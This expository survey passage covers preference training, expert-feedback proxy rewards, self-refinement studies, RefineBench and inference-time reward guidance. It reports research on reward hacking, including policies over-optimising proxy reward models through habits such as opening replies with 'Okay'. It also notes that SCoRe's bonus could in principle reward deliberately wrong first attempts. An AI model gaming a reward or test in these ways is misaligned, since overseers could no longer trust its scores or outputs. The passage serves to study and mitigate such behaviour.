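Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it covers a wider range of answers. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. On most tasks this helped little, even though the policy saw the same pairs. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data can be slightly out of date. Answer quality did not explain the advantage either, since pairs written by the finished online policy barely improved the offline policy. Those pairs were presumably too far from anything the offline policy would write itself. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy.

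The loss function may explain why the source of the answers matters. A policy can reduce the loss by making both answers in a pair less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. In these experiments the preferred answers did become less likely, especially in offline training. When this happens, training widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities without determining what the policy will write instead. With on-policy data, the next batch of pairs includes these new answers.

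Zhang and colleagues found that fresh answers explain only part of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO. They gave both methods the same initial comparisons, and iterative DPO did better with policies of 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights. But iterative DPO also used a separate preference model, which judged generated answers more accurately than the preferences implied by the offline policy. They then trained a policy on the original pairs, using the preference model's probabilities as labels and generating no new answers. This policy performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less time to train.

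Tang and colleagues had also found that separate preference models were more accurate, but they doubted that accuracy explained the gap, because policies that classified pairs better did not write better answers. That evidence concerns policies acting as classifiers, so it doesn't rule out that a policy benefits from better labels, which Zhang and colleagues tested.

Online training can even work less well than offline training. In *CroCo* (2026), which tunes models across languages, online DPO did worse than offline DPO when the reward model was separate from the policy. The offline version used that reward model only once, to label a fixed dataset, so it did not need accurate scores for a changing policy's answers. Fresh answers probably help only while the feedback source can still judge them. They also have to contain behaviour worth reinforcing. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*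 (2026) notes that online methods depend on what the policy generates, so they struggle to teach behaviour it rarely produces.

### Written feedback from an expert

A comparison gives a reward model one bit of information, whereas a written critique can explain what is wrong with an answer. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether critiques could reduce the number of answers an expert has to assess. In the basic loop, the policy trains against a proxy reward until it over-optimises. Training then stops while the expert writes feedback on the latest answers and the researchers use it to update the proxy, after which training resumes.

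The "expert" was a stronger language model, not a person. It wrote a detailed critique of each answer and scored it out of 100. In the first setting, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read AI alignment research proposals and planned a first experiment for each, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The proxy in each setting was based on the same small model as the policy.

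Ye and Benton report the "performance gap recovered":

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{J - J_0}{J_{\max} - J_0}$$

Here $J$ is the expert's average score after training, $J_0$ is the score before training, and $J_{\max}$ is the score after training directly on the expert's grades. Direct training used on the order of 100,000 grades and raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Recovering 35% of the gap therefore means gaining about 14 points for stories and 6 for research plans.

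As a baseline, the researchers trained against the small model's own grades and never updated the proxy. This recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans. Even these results depended partly on the expert, who scored checkpoints during training so that the researchers could keep the last one before the decline.

The table compares the methods. The savings are relative to direct training on the expert's grades.

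| Method | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert samples | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy never updated | 8% | Only to decide when to stop | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Rubrics updated in context | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, less feedback | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
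| Fine-tuned proxy, most feedback | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | Smaller saving |

The in-context version changes only the proxy's grading instructions. A strong model reads ten of the expert's critiques and turns them into a rubric. For stories, the researchers generated 20 rubrics and kept the three whose grades best matched the expert's on other answers. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded 100 new answers to check whether real quality had dropped. If it had clearly dropped, the researchers wrote new rubrics. The expert spent most of their effort on choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimisation, and very little on the critiques.

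The first rubrics for stories were useful, but new ones written after the policy had over-optimised did not raise the expert's score much further. Ye and Benton think that once a policy has over-optimised, prompt changes can no longer correct the proxy's judgement well enough. For research plans, the baseline recovered slightly more of the gap than the rubrics did. Putting complete examples of the expert's grading in the prompt was generally less effective than using a rubric and led to faster over-optimisation.

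They also borrowed an idea from active learning and tried to select more informative answers for the expert's feedback. One method chose the answers whose grades varied most when the proxy graded them repeatedly, and another chose those on which proxy and expert disagreed most. Neither improved the proxy more than random selection did. Two rubrics written from the same answers differed more than the selection methods did on average, so any benefit from better samples may have been too small to notice.

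The fine-tuning version trains the proxy's weights on the expert's critiques and scores. It updates the proxy every few hundred steps instead of waiting for over-optimisation. For stories, the smallest version began with 3,000 graded answers and added 1,500 per round, while the largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000. The first batch needs to be large because training on only a few examples made the proxy agree less with the expert than before.

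The critiques were essential. Training against a proxy that had learned only from the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round, even when the proxy had as much data as the largest version. A proxy trained only on critiques did as well as one trained on both. This would be useful with human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to decide whether it deserves 62 or 65.

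In a separate test, Ye and Benton retrained the story-writing model from scratch, each time against the fine-tuned proxy from a different round. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the proxy from the first round, which had been fine-tuned only on the untrained policy's stories, did not.

It would be cheaper to predict over-optimisation than to keep checking for it. If each training step changes an answer's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, the expert's average score should change by about

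$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[A_{\mathrm{expert}}\, A_{\mathrm{proxy}}\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and each $A$ is how far an answer's score lies above the average for its prompt. The expert's score should then rise as long as the two sets of scores correlate positively. In practice it sometimes fell anyway. Some failures, such as incoherent or extremely long answers, spread too suddenly for this approximation. Agreement between proxy and expert was useful for choosing between similar proxies, but it could not replace the checks.

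Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. The savings might also differ with people. The rubric method used around 3,000 expert samples for stories, which would take a person 500 hours at ten minutes each.

### Training on the feedback text

Another option is to train the policy on written feedback without any proxy reward. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, call their version a feedback-conditional policy. The model learns to produce an answer from the prompt together with the feedback that the answer received. If $F(f \mid x, y)$ is the probability that answer $y$ receives feedback $f$, the policy it should learn is

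$$\pi(y \mid x, f) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, F(f \mid x, y)$$

Bad answers are useful here too, because the model learns from them what attracts criticism. At inference, the prompt includes the feedback the user would like to give, such as "correct and clear", and the model writes an answer to match it.

After a first stage on a fixed dataset, training continues in rounds. In each round, the model writes answers with positive feedback in the prompt, receives new feedback on them, and trains on each answer together with its new feedback. If an answer meant to earn praise is criticised instead, the model trains on it as an example of a criticised answer.

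The small model GPT-5-nano supplied the feedback in the experiments. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was 27.0% before training, 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the rounds with new feedback. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, reached 38.4% using numerical scores from GPT-5-nano. Qwen2.5-7B had also learned to distinguish praise from harsh criticism. On one of the five sets, it solved 68.5% of problems when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism.

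When the desired feedback mentioned brevity, the loop made answers progressively shorter. Short answers received praise for being concise, and training on them produced even shorter ones, until Luo and colleagues removed such feedback from the prompts. Their method also relied on scores more than the paper's title suggests. They used the correctness of answers to select the first training data, and numerical scores to decide which feedback counted as positive.

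### Penalties that evolve during training

Dynalize, a method from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leaves the reward model as it is and corrects its scores during training. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers along with their scores. It looks for bad habits among the high-scoring answers and can add one new penalty to a list. A judge then checks every answer against the list, and the reward becomes

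$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where $B_t$ is the current list, $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of each penalty. The system removes a penalty when none of the sampled answers triggers it any more.

Baldo and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion weights to write counselling replies, and separately to write stories. With the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". On external tests, also graded by a language model, the counselling score peaked at 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 6, then fell to 3.37. With penalties added, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The final story score, out of 100, was 54.8 without penalties and 60.5 with them. The model that graded the tests had also written the penalties, but grading by two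 other models confirmed the result for counselling.

Dynalize can penalise a habit only after it has appeared, so Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model beforehand. They built about 15,000 pairs in which the better reply avoided the habits found in the counselling run, and added these to the original 30,000. The policy over-optimised the retrained reward model too, mostly through new habits. The added pairs covered the ways a policy had exploited the old reward model, but included no replies from a policy trained against the new one. Collecting such replies would take another round, and Wolf and colleagues still found some over-optimisation after four rounds.

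## Drafting, criticising and rewriting an answer

A model can also improve an answer by drafting, criticising and rewriting it, without any change to its weights. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *RefineBench* that about 10% of 159,134 queries from real ChatGPT conversations asked for some kind of refinement. Some users said what was wrong, which calls for guided refinement, while others left the model to find the problems itself, which is self-refinement.

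### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop its first well-known form. One model does all the work, with a separate prompt for drafting, criticising and rewriting:

1. The model writes a first answer $y_0$ to the input $x$.
2. It reads $x$ and the latest answer $y_t$, and writes feedback $f_t$. Examples in the prompt steer it towards feedback that points to a specific passage and proposes a concrete change.
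3. The loop stops if the feedback contains a stop signal, or after four rounds.
4. Otherwise the model reads the whole history and writes the next version, and the loop returns to step 2.

In the notation for policies and contexts, step 4 is

$$y_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t)$$

and the keeping rule is normally to use the last version. In one example, the task is to add up the numbers from 1 to $n$. The draft adds them one at a time, the feedback calls this slow and suggests the formula $n(n+1)/2$, and the second version uses the formula.

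Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4's score for writing a sentence that includes up to 30 given concepts rose from 15% to 45%. The share of programs it sped up rose from 27% to 36%. In dialogue, its refined replies beat its first ones by about 75% to 25% in evaluations. Most of the gain came in the first round or two.

Specific feedback worked better than generic feedback. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

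Revising answers improved mathematics much less than other tasks. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not improve. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gains exceeded five points when an outside source could identify wrong answers.

Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed attempts at mathematics and code optimisation. In 33% of them the feedback gave the wrong location for the error, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. Only 6% failed because the model applied good feedback incorrectly. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model was much worse at critiquing than at rewriting.

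### The dispute over reasoning

Other early studies reported large gains from revision on reasoning problems. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that some of these studies had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. A loop that does this can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice test it also gives the model extra guesses.

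They repeated the experiments with and without this help. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Revision stops at the right answer | Two revisions without outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
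| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request for feedback, but neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Llama 2 improved on its first answers with any of them. The researchers concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Huang and colleagues also retested the sentence-writing task from Self-Refine. In the original experiment, revision raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%, but the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they put better instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

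The two papers' findings are more alike than their titles suggest, since Madaan and colleagues also found almost no gain in mathematics. The sentence-writing result is more damaging because it shows that a better first prompt can achieve more than the whole loop, but it concerns only one of the seven tasks.

### When revision raises accuracy

Revision can repair wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Suppose a model gets a fraction $p$ of questions right at first. Revision repairs a fraction $r$ of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction $d$ of the right ones. The share of right answers is then $p(1-d) + (1-p)r$. Subtracting $p$ gives the gain:

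$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

This is positive exactly when

$$p < \frac{r}{r+d}$$

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give this rule in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* and call it elementary accounting. Zhang (2026) had stated the formula for the gain a month earlier in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*

Suppose a model repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, so $r = 0.2$ and $d = 0.1$. If it starts with 50 right answers out of 100, it repairs 10 and spoils 5, a gain of 5 points. If it starts with 80, it repairs 4 and spoils 8, a loss of 4 points. It breaks even at an initial accuracy of two thirds.

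More rounds don't solve this problem. If $r$ and $d$ stayed the same, accuracy would move towards $r/(r+d)$ from any starting point. After five rounds, the first model would be at about 64% and the second at about 69%. In practice, the rates change from round to round, partly because models probably fix the easiest errors first.

Two of Zhang's results show how much the effect of rewriting depends on how many first answers were right. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on yes-or-no reading questions both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model also changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because only 17% of its first answers were right. The larger model made that mistake on only 5% of its right answers, yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers were right.

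Zhang tested 29 open models on these two sets and on a set of causal reasoning problems. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Some of the large gains may have little to do with reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that in small and mid-sized models, fixing an answer's format can be mistaken for self-correction. A grading program may reject a right answer in the wrong format, then accept it once the model fixes the format.

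The wording of a revision request affects how often models correct wrong answers and how often they spoil right ones. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same first answers to the reading questions. Average accuracy fell with all five instructions, but least with a neutral one. When pressed harder to change their answers, the models spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

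A system could also decide case by case whether to revise. Zhang trained classifiers to make this decision from the first answer and signs of the model's confidence in it. With Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model always revised and 86.0% with the classifier. But on the causal problems, always revising raised one Qwen coding model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the classifier gave no further improvement. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the saved records don't establish that the test data stayed separate from the tuning.

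### Tasks that are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and found more favourable results. They chose tasks on which they expected revision to help. One was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a formula holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check.

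On these puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. It corrected nearly three quarters of its wrong answers and didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%. Across the parts of a broader reasoning test, the average gain tended to be larger where answers were easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This figure is only a rough guide because language models rated how easy each part was to check.

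Revision can also raise overall accuracy while making many right answers wrong. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, although it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 17% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because so few of its first answers were right. This pattern looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes.

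Codenames is a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 similarly replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

Stronger models gained less, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview improving only from 80.9% to 82.3% on the open-ended part of the broader reasoning test. Yang and colleagues also found that scores changed by at most about three points in either direction when two cheaper models revised mathematics and programming answers. The strongest models may behave differently, since none of these experiments had them revise their answers.

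### RefineBench

Most of these tasks have short answers that a program can mark. Lee and colleagues built RefineBench to include essays and legal analysis too, and to compare self-refinement with guided refinement on the same problems. Its 1,000 problems come from 11 fields, including mathematics (32%), humanities and social science (19%), and law (14%). The sources include the California bar exam, essay exams from South Korean universities and Humanity's Last Exam.

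Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no questions, ten on average. A few checklists came from the institutions that set the problems. For the rest, language models drafted a checklist from a reference answer and the researchers edited it. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 checklist items and judged 96% of them appropriate. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and in a separate check its decisions matched human judgements 90% of the time.

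Lee and colleagues tested 34 models, each of which gave a first answer and up to four revisions. An answer passed only if it satisfied every item on a checklist. For self-refinement, they asked the model to keep refining its answer unless there was absolutely nothing left to improve. For guided refinement, they gave the model the checklist items that its last answer had failed, reworded as instructions, so "Does the response accurately…?" became "The response should accurately…".

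| Model | First answer | Self-refinement, turn 5 | Guided refinement, turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.1% | 5.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Self-refinement changed pass rates by between −2.5 and +2.6 points, and no model finished above 31.3%. Models typically stopped revising around the third or fourth turn, although most of their answers still failed. Some changes were larger within individual fields, such as Claude Opus 4.1's gain of 7.8 points in law.

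The pass rate also understates the decline. For Llama 4 Maverick, it fell by less than two points, but the share of checklist items its answers satisfied fell from 47.3% to 37.5%.

With guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 81.7% after one revision. Lee and colleagues write that most large models passed 90% by the fifth turn, but in their detailed results only 11 of the 34 models did so by the strict measure. These were ten proprietary models and DeepSeek-R1.

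### What the models were missing

The contrast suggests that the better models can make most changes once those changes have been identified. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving two models the complete checklist without indicating which items their answers had failed, so the models had to check their answers against it themselves.

| Information given to the model | Llama-3.1-70B, turn 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, turn 5 |
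|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Full checklist, failed items not marked | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| Failed items | 69.7% | 94.7% |

The full checklist closed about two thirds of the gap between self-refinement and guided refinement for Llama, and 70% of it for Gemini. So identifying what a good answer had to contain was a larger problem than finding where the draft fell short. A model can't necessarily work out those requirements by rereading its own draft.

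In reasoning problems, it is usually clear what counts as a correct answer, but mistakes are hard to find. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) reviews earlier studies and identifies error detection, rather than correction, as the main bottleneck. The failures in Self-Refine only partly fit this finding, because the feedback proposed the wrong fix more often than it pointed to the wrong place.

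Guided refinement on RefineBench may be too easy, because the feedback and the test use the same checklist. Some items contain the solution. In one biology problem, the model must pick the three correct statements about mimicry from a list of eight. A checklist item includes the answer "1, 4, and 8", so a model that fails this item receives the answer with its feedback. Other items reveal much less. For a problem about identifying a chess player from the moves of a game, the checklist requires the right player's name but doesn't give it.

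In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave models feedback on only half of the checklist items. The models fixed most of what the feedback covered but made little progress on the rest. This is consistent with the objection, since a model that only adds what is in the feedback would do the same.

But the task is not trivial, or Llama-3.1-8B would have finished well above 30%. Models differ widely in how well they follow ten precise instructions without breaking anything else. The guided scores probably show what models can do with complete and exact feedback, which is far more than they get from a user who writes "make the second part clearer".

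The checklists may also make self-refinement look worse than it is. One item for a physics problem requires the answer to *begin* by relating photon statistics to the required accuracy. A correct solution could fail that item, and the model would have no information about why.

### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also train a model to revise well. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and a set of competition mathematics problems. Before training, revising its answers lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

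The researchers first tried training the model by imitation, using its own successful revisions in one version and wrong answers paired with right ones in another. Neither version gave the model much ability to correct mistakes, and the researchers identified two reasons for this.

One problem, which DAgger addresses, is that the model learned to correct a fixed collection of old mistakes but began making different ones as training changed it. Its success at correcting the old mistakes kept rising while its success at correcting its own new answers fell. The model may also learn not to revise at all. When the researchers added examples of right answers that should stay as they were, one version no longer turned any wrong answer right or any right answer wrong.

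Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts fixes the first problem but not the second. On the training problems, a model can get as much reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer as by learning to correct itself. In the experiment, both attempts improved, but the gain from the first to the second did not grow.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, $y_2$, and uses a strong KL penalty to keep the first attempt, $y_1$, close to what the original model would write:

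$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_2)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Since the first attempt can hardly change, the model can only earn more by revising better. The second stage rewards both attempts and gives the second one a bonus for progress:

$$b = \alpha\,\big(r(y_2) - r(y_1)\big)$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the second attempt receives $1+\alpha$ for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and $-\alpha$ for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues prefer an $\alpha$ above 1. A wrong answer followed by a right one then receives more in total than two right answers, so a model could in principle increase its reward by deliberately getting the first attempt wrong. The results show no obvious sign of this, as first attempts also became more accurate.

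The table converts the published results into the rates $r$ and $d$.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers repaired ($r$) | Right answers spoiled ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Imitation of successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Imitation of wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

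SCoRe made the model somewhat better at correcting wrong answers and far better at leaving correct ones unchanged. The break-even accuracy, $r/(r+d)$, rose from 24% to 86%. Removing the first stage halved the gain from revision, to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus reduced it to 2.6. For programming problems, Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro, and revision raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

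The practical benefit in mathematics was smaller than it appears from these figures. The researchers also trained a model to answer only once, and it scored 61.8%. SCoRe's final answers scored 2.6 points higher, but it had to write every solution twice. Kumar and colleagues trained SCoRe for only one revision, so later rounds may work less well.

### Revision inside a chain of thought

Reasoning models now do much of the drafting, criticising and rewriting in a long chain of thought before the user sees an answer. They try an approach, check it and often start again. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark these turns. This all happens within one output instead of in separate steps with separate prompts.

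This ability helps only slightly when a model revises a finished answer. On RefineBench, the reasoning version of one Qwen3 model gained 1.4 points from self-refinement, while the ordinary version lost 1.6. A longer chain of thought raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores but did not make its later refinement turns much more useful.

Lee and colleagues found that the average length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell by 70% after its first answer, and that expressions associated with checking and correction became much rarer. In one example, its reasoning in the first turn covered several approaches to a probability problem. By the third turn, the reasoning mainly confirmed that the existing solution was consistent and concluded that no substantial changes were needed.

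DeepSeek-R1's results also show that $r$ and $d$ can change sharply between rounds. In the first revision, the model spoiled about 6% of the checklist items it had satisfied. In the second, it spoiled about 43% of the items it had satisfied and repaired only about 14% of those it had failed.

Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models gain less from a separate revision because they have already corrected themselves while reasoning. This is consistent with the formula for the gain. Checking inside the chain of thought raises $p$ and presumably lowers $r$, since the remaining errors are ones the model has already missed at least once.

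More checking inside the chain doesn't always help either. Yang and colleagues cite research in which a single chain of thought, beyond a certain length, did worse than several independent attempts with the same total budget. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in small self-correcting models, whose accuracy can fall as their reasoning gets longer.

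## Improving an answer against a reward model during inference

A language model that revises its own answer often can't evaluate whether the new version is better. A reward model can score the versions while the language model's weights stay fixed. The score doesn't directly show what is wrong with an answer, but a system can use it to choose among finished answers, steer the choice of each token during generation, or guide a series of rewrites.

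### Best-of-N

The simplest of these methods is best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ independent answers to the prompt $x$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_1, \dots, y_N} r(x, y_i)$$

If a fraction $p$ of the policy's answers are good, the chance that at least one of $N$ is good is $1-(1-p)^N$. A 90% chance takes 22 answers when $p$ is 10%, 230 when it is 1% and about 2,300 when it is 0.1%. The method therefore takes a lot of computation on problems the policy rarely solves. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, solving each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), accuracy typically levels off beyond several hundred samples.

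The reward model also has to recognise a good answer when the policy produces one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit for any method that samples answers from a policy and scores them. Let $C$ measure how rare the desired answer is, so that $C$ is 100 if the policy writes it once in 100 tries. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical error (root mean square) on the policy's answers. In the worst case, the real quality of the chosen answer falls short by at least

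$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$$

With $C = 100$ and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.25. A reward model can be accurate on average and still badly misjudge rare answers, because they barely affect the average. As $N$ grows, best-of-N samples more of these rare answers, including bad ones with high scores, so it eventually over-optimises the score.

### Scoring each token

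Reward-guided decoding uses the score while the policy is still writing. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, introduced a simple version. At each step, the policy proposes its $k$ most probable next tokens, and the reward model scores the text so far with each of them added. The total for a candidate token $v$ is

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w \, r(x, y_{<t}, v)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $\mathrm{LM}$ is the policy's own score for the token, and $w$ sets how much the reward counts. The greedy version takes the token with the highest total. Suppose the policy's scores for two tokens are 5 and 4, and their rewards are 1 and 2. With $w = 0.5$ the first token wins by 5.5 to 5, and with $w = 1.5$ the second wins by 7 to 6.5.

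TAMER chose its actions similarly, by scoring every option. ARGS makes this workable for text by scoring only a few candidate tokens at each step, usually ten. In one test with a small model, the scoring made generation 1.9 times slower.

With a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, ARGS raised the average reward by about 20% over greedy decoding. The reward model that scored the answers had also guided the choice of tokens, so this mainly shows that the steering worked. When GPT-4 judged answers to 300 prompts, ARGS won or tied 64% of comparisons with greedy decoding, but only 54% with a common form of random sampling. Since ties count in ARGS's favour, 54% is little evidence of an advantage.

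The reward model was trained on complete answers, but ARGS uses it to score partial ones. Raising the reward weight $w$ increased the average reward only up to a point, and large values made answers less coherent. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight makes ARGS prioritise immediate reward over the quality of the whole answer.

In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) compared ARGS and best-of-64 with their method, GGRO. GGRO intervenes only where the policy is very uncertain about the next token. It uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which token would raise the score most, inserts that token, and lets the policy continue to the next uncertain point. It tries this a few times for each stretch of text and keeps the highest-scoring version.

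The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in the steering, graded helpfulness. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Helpfulness | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 8.03 | 44.1% | Not reported |
| ARGS | 8.12 | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 8.67 | 52.5% | 1,293 |
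| GGRO | 8.75 | 54.0% | 367 |

With a smaller policy and a weaker reward model, ARGS lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from 39.5% to 37.3%, while best-of-64 raised it to 44.2%. Scoring individual tokens seems to require a better reward model than scoring finished answers does.

### One round of Test-Time Preference Optimization

These methods use the score without giving the policy any reasons for it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, have the policy work out the reasons itself. Their method, TPO, runs as follows:

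1. The policy writes $N$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the system stores answers and scores in a cache.
2. The system picks the answers with the highest and lowest scores in the cache.
3. The policy reads the prompt and both answers, and explains the strengths and weaknesses that make one better than the other.
4. The policy turns this explanation into instructions for improving the better answer.
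5. The policy writes $N$ new answers that follow the instructions. The reward model scores them, and they join the cache.

The system repeats steps 2 to 5 for up to $D$ rounds, then returns the highest-scoring answer in the cache. Li and colleagues call the explanation a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient", by analogy with training. The method computes no derivatives and changes only the model's context.

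In one example, the prompt was "How do you get water in the desert?" The best initial answer described five methods, including wells, rainwater collection and nets that catch fog. The worst was a single sentence about digging a hole or collecting dew. The policy's explanation listed detail as a strength of the best answer and oversimplification as a weakness of the worst. The instructions were to include real examples, limitations, practical tips and references.

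The new answer was about two thirds longer than the first and gave no references. It mentioned Bedouin wells, rainwater harvesting in the Negev and fog nets in the Atacama, but it also recommended water-efficient appliances, which are of little use to someone stranded in a desert.

TPO falls between self-refinement and guided refinement, because a reward model ranks the answers but the policy has to infer the reasons for the ranking. If it infers the wrong reasons, the harm is limited, since the reward model scores the new answers and the system can still return an earlier one. Comparing two answers seems to help. In a baseline, the policy criticised and rewrote the best answer without seeing the worst. From the second round on, this raised the reward less than TPO did, and it added little for models that had already had preference training.

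### TPO's results

The main experiments sampled five initial answers, then five more in each of two rounds, for a total of 15. The policy was Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on example answers but not on preferences. For comparison, the table includes Meta's preference-trained version, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and a larger TPO run with five rounds of 20 samples.

| Test | SFT model | SFT model with TPO | Larger TPO run | Instruct model |
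|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 44.1 | 69.7 | 77.5 | 59.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 16.8% | 40.5% | 55.7% | 34.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 27.8% | 33.0% | 37.8% | 36.9% |
| MATH-500 | 61.8% | 71.2% | 71.8% | 66.4% |
| HH-RLHF, average reward | −4.1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. When a second reward model guided the loop, the Arena-Hard score was 70.5. TPO also helped models that had already gone through preference training, raising the Instruct model's Arena-Hard score to 69.5.

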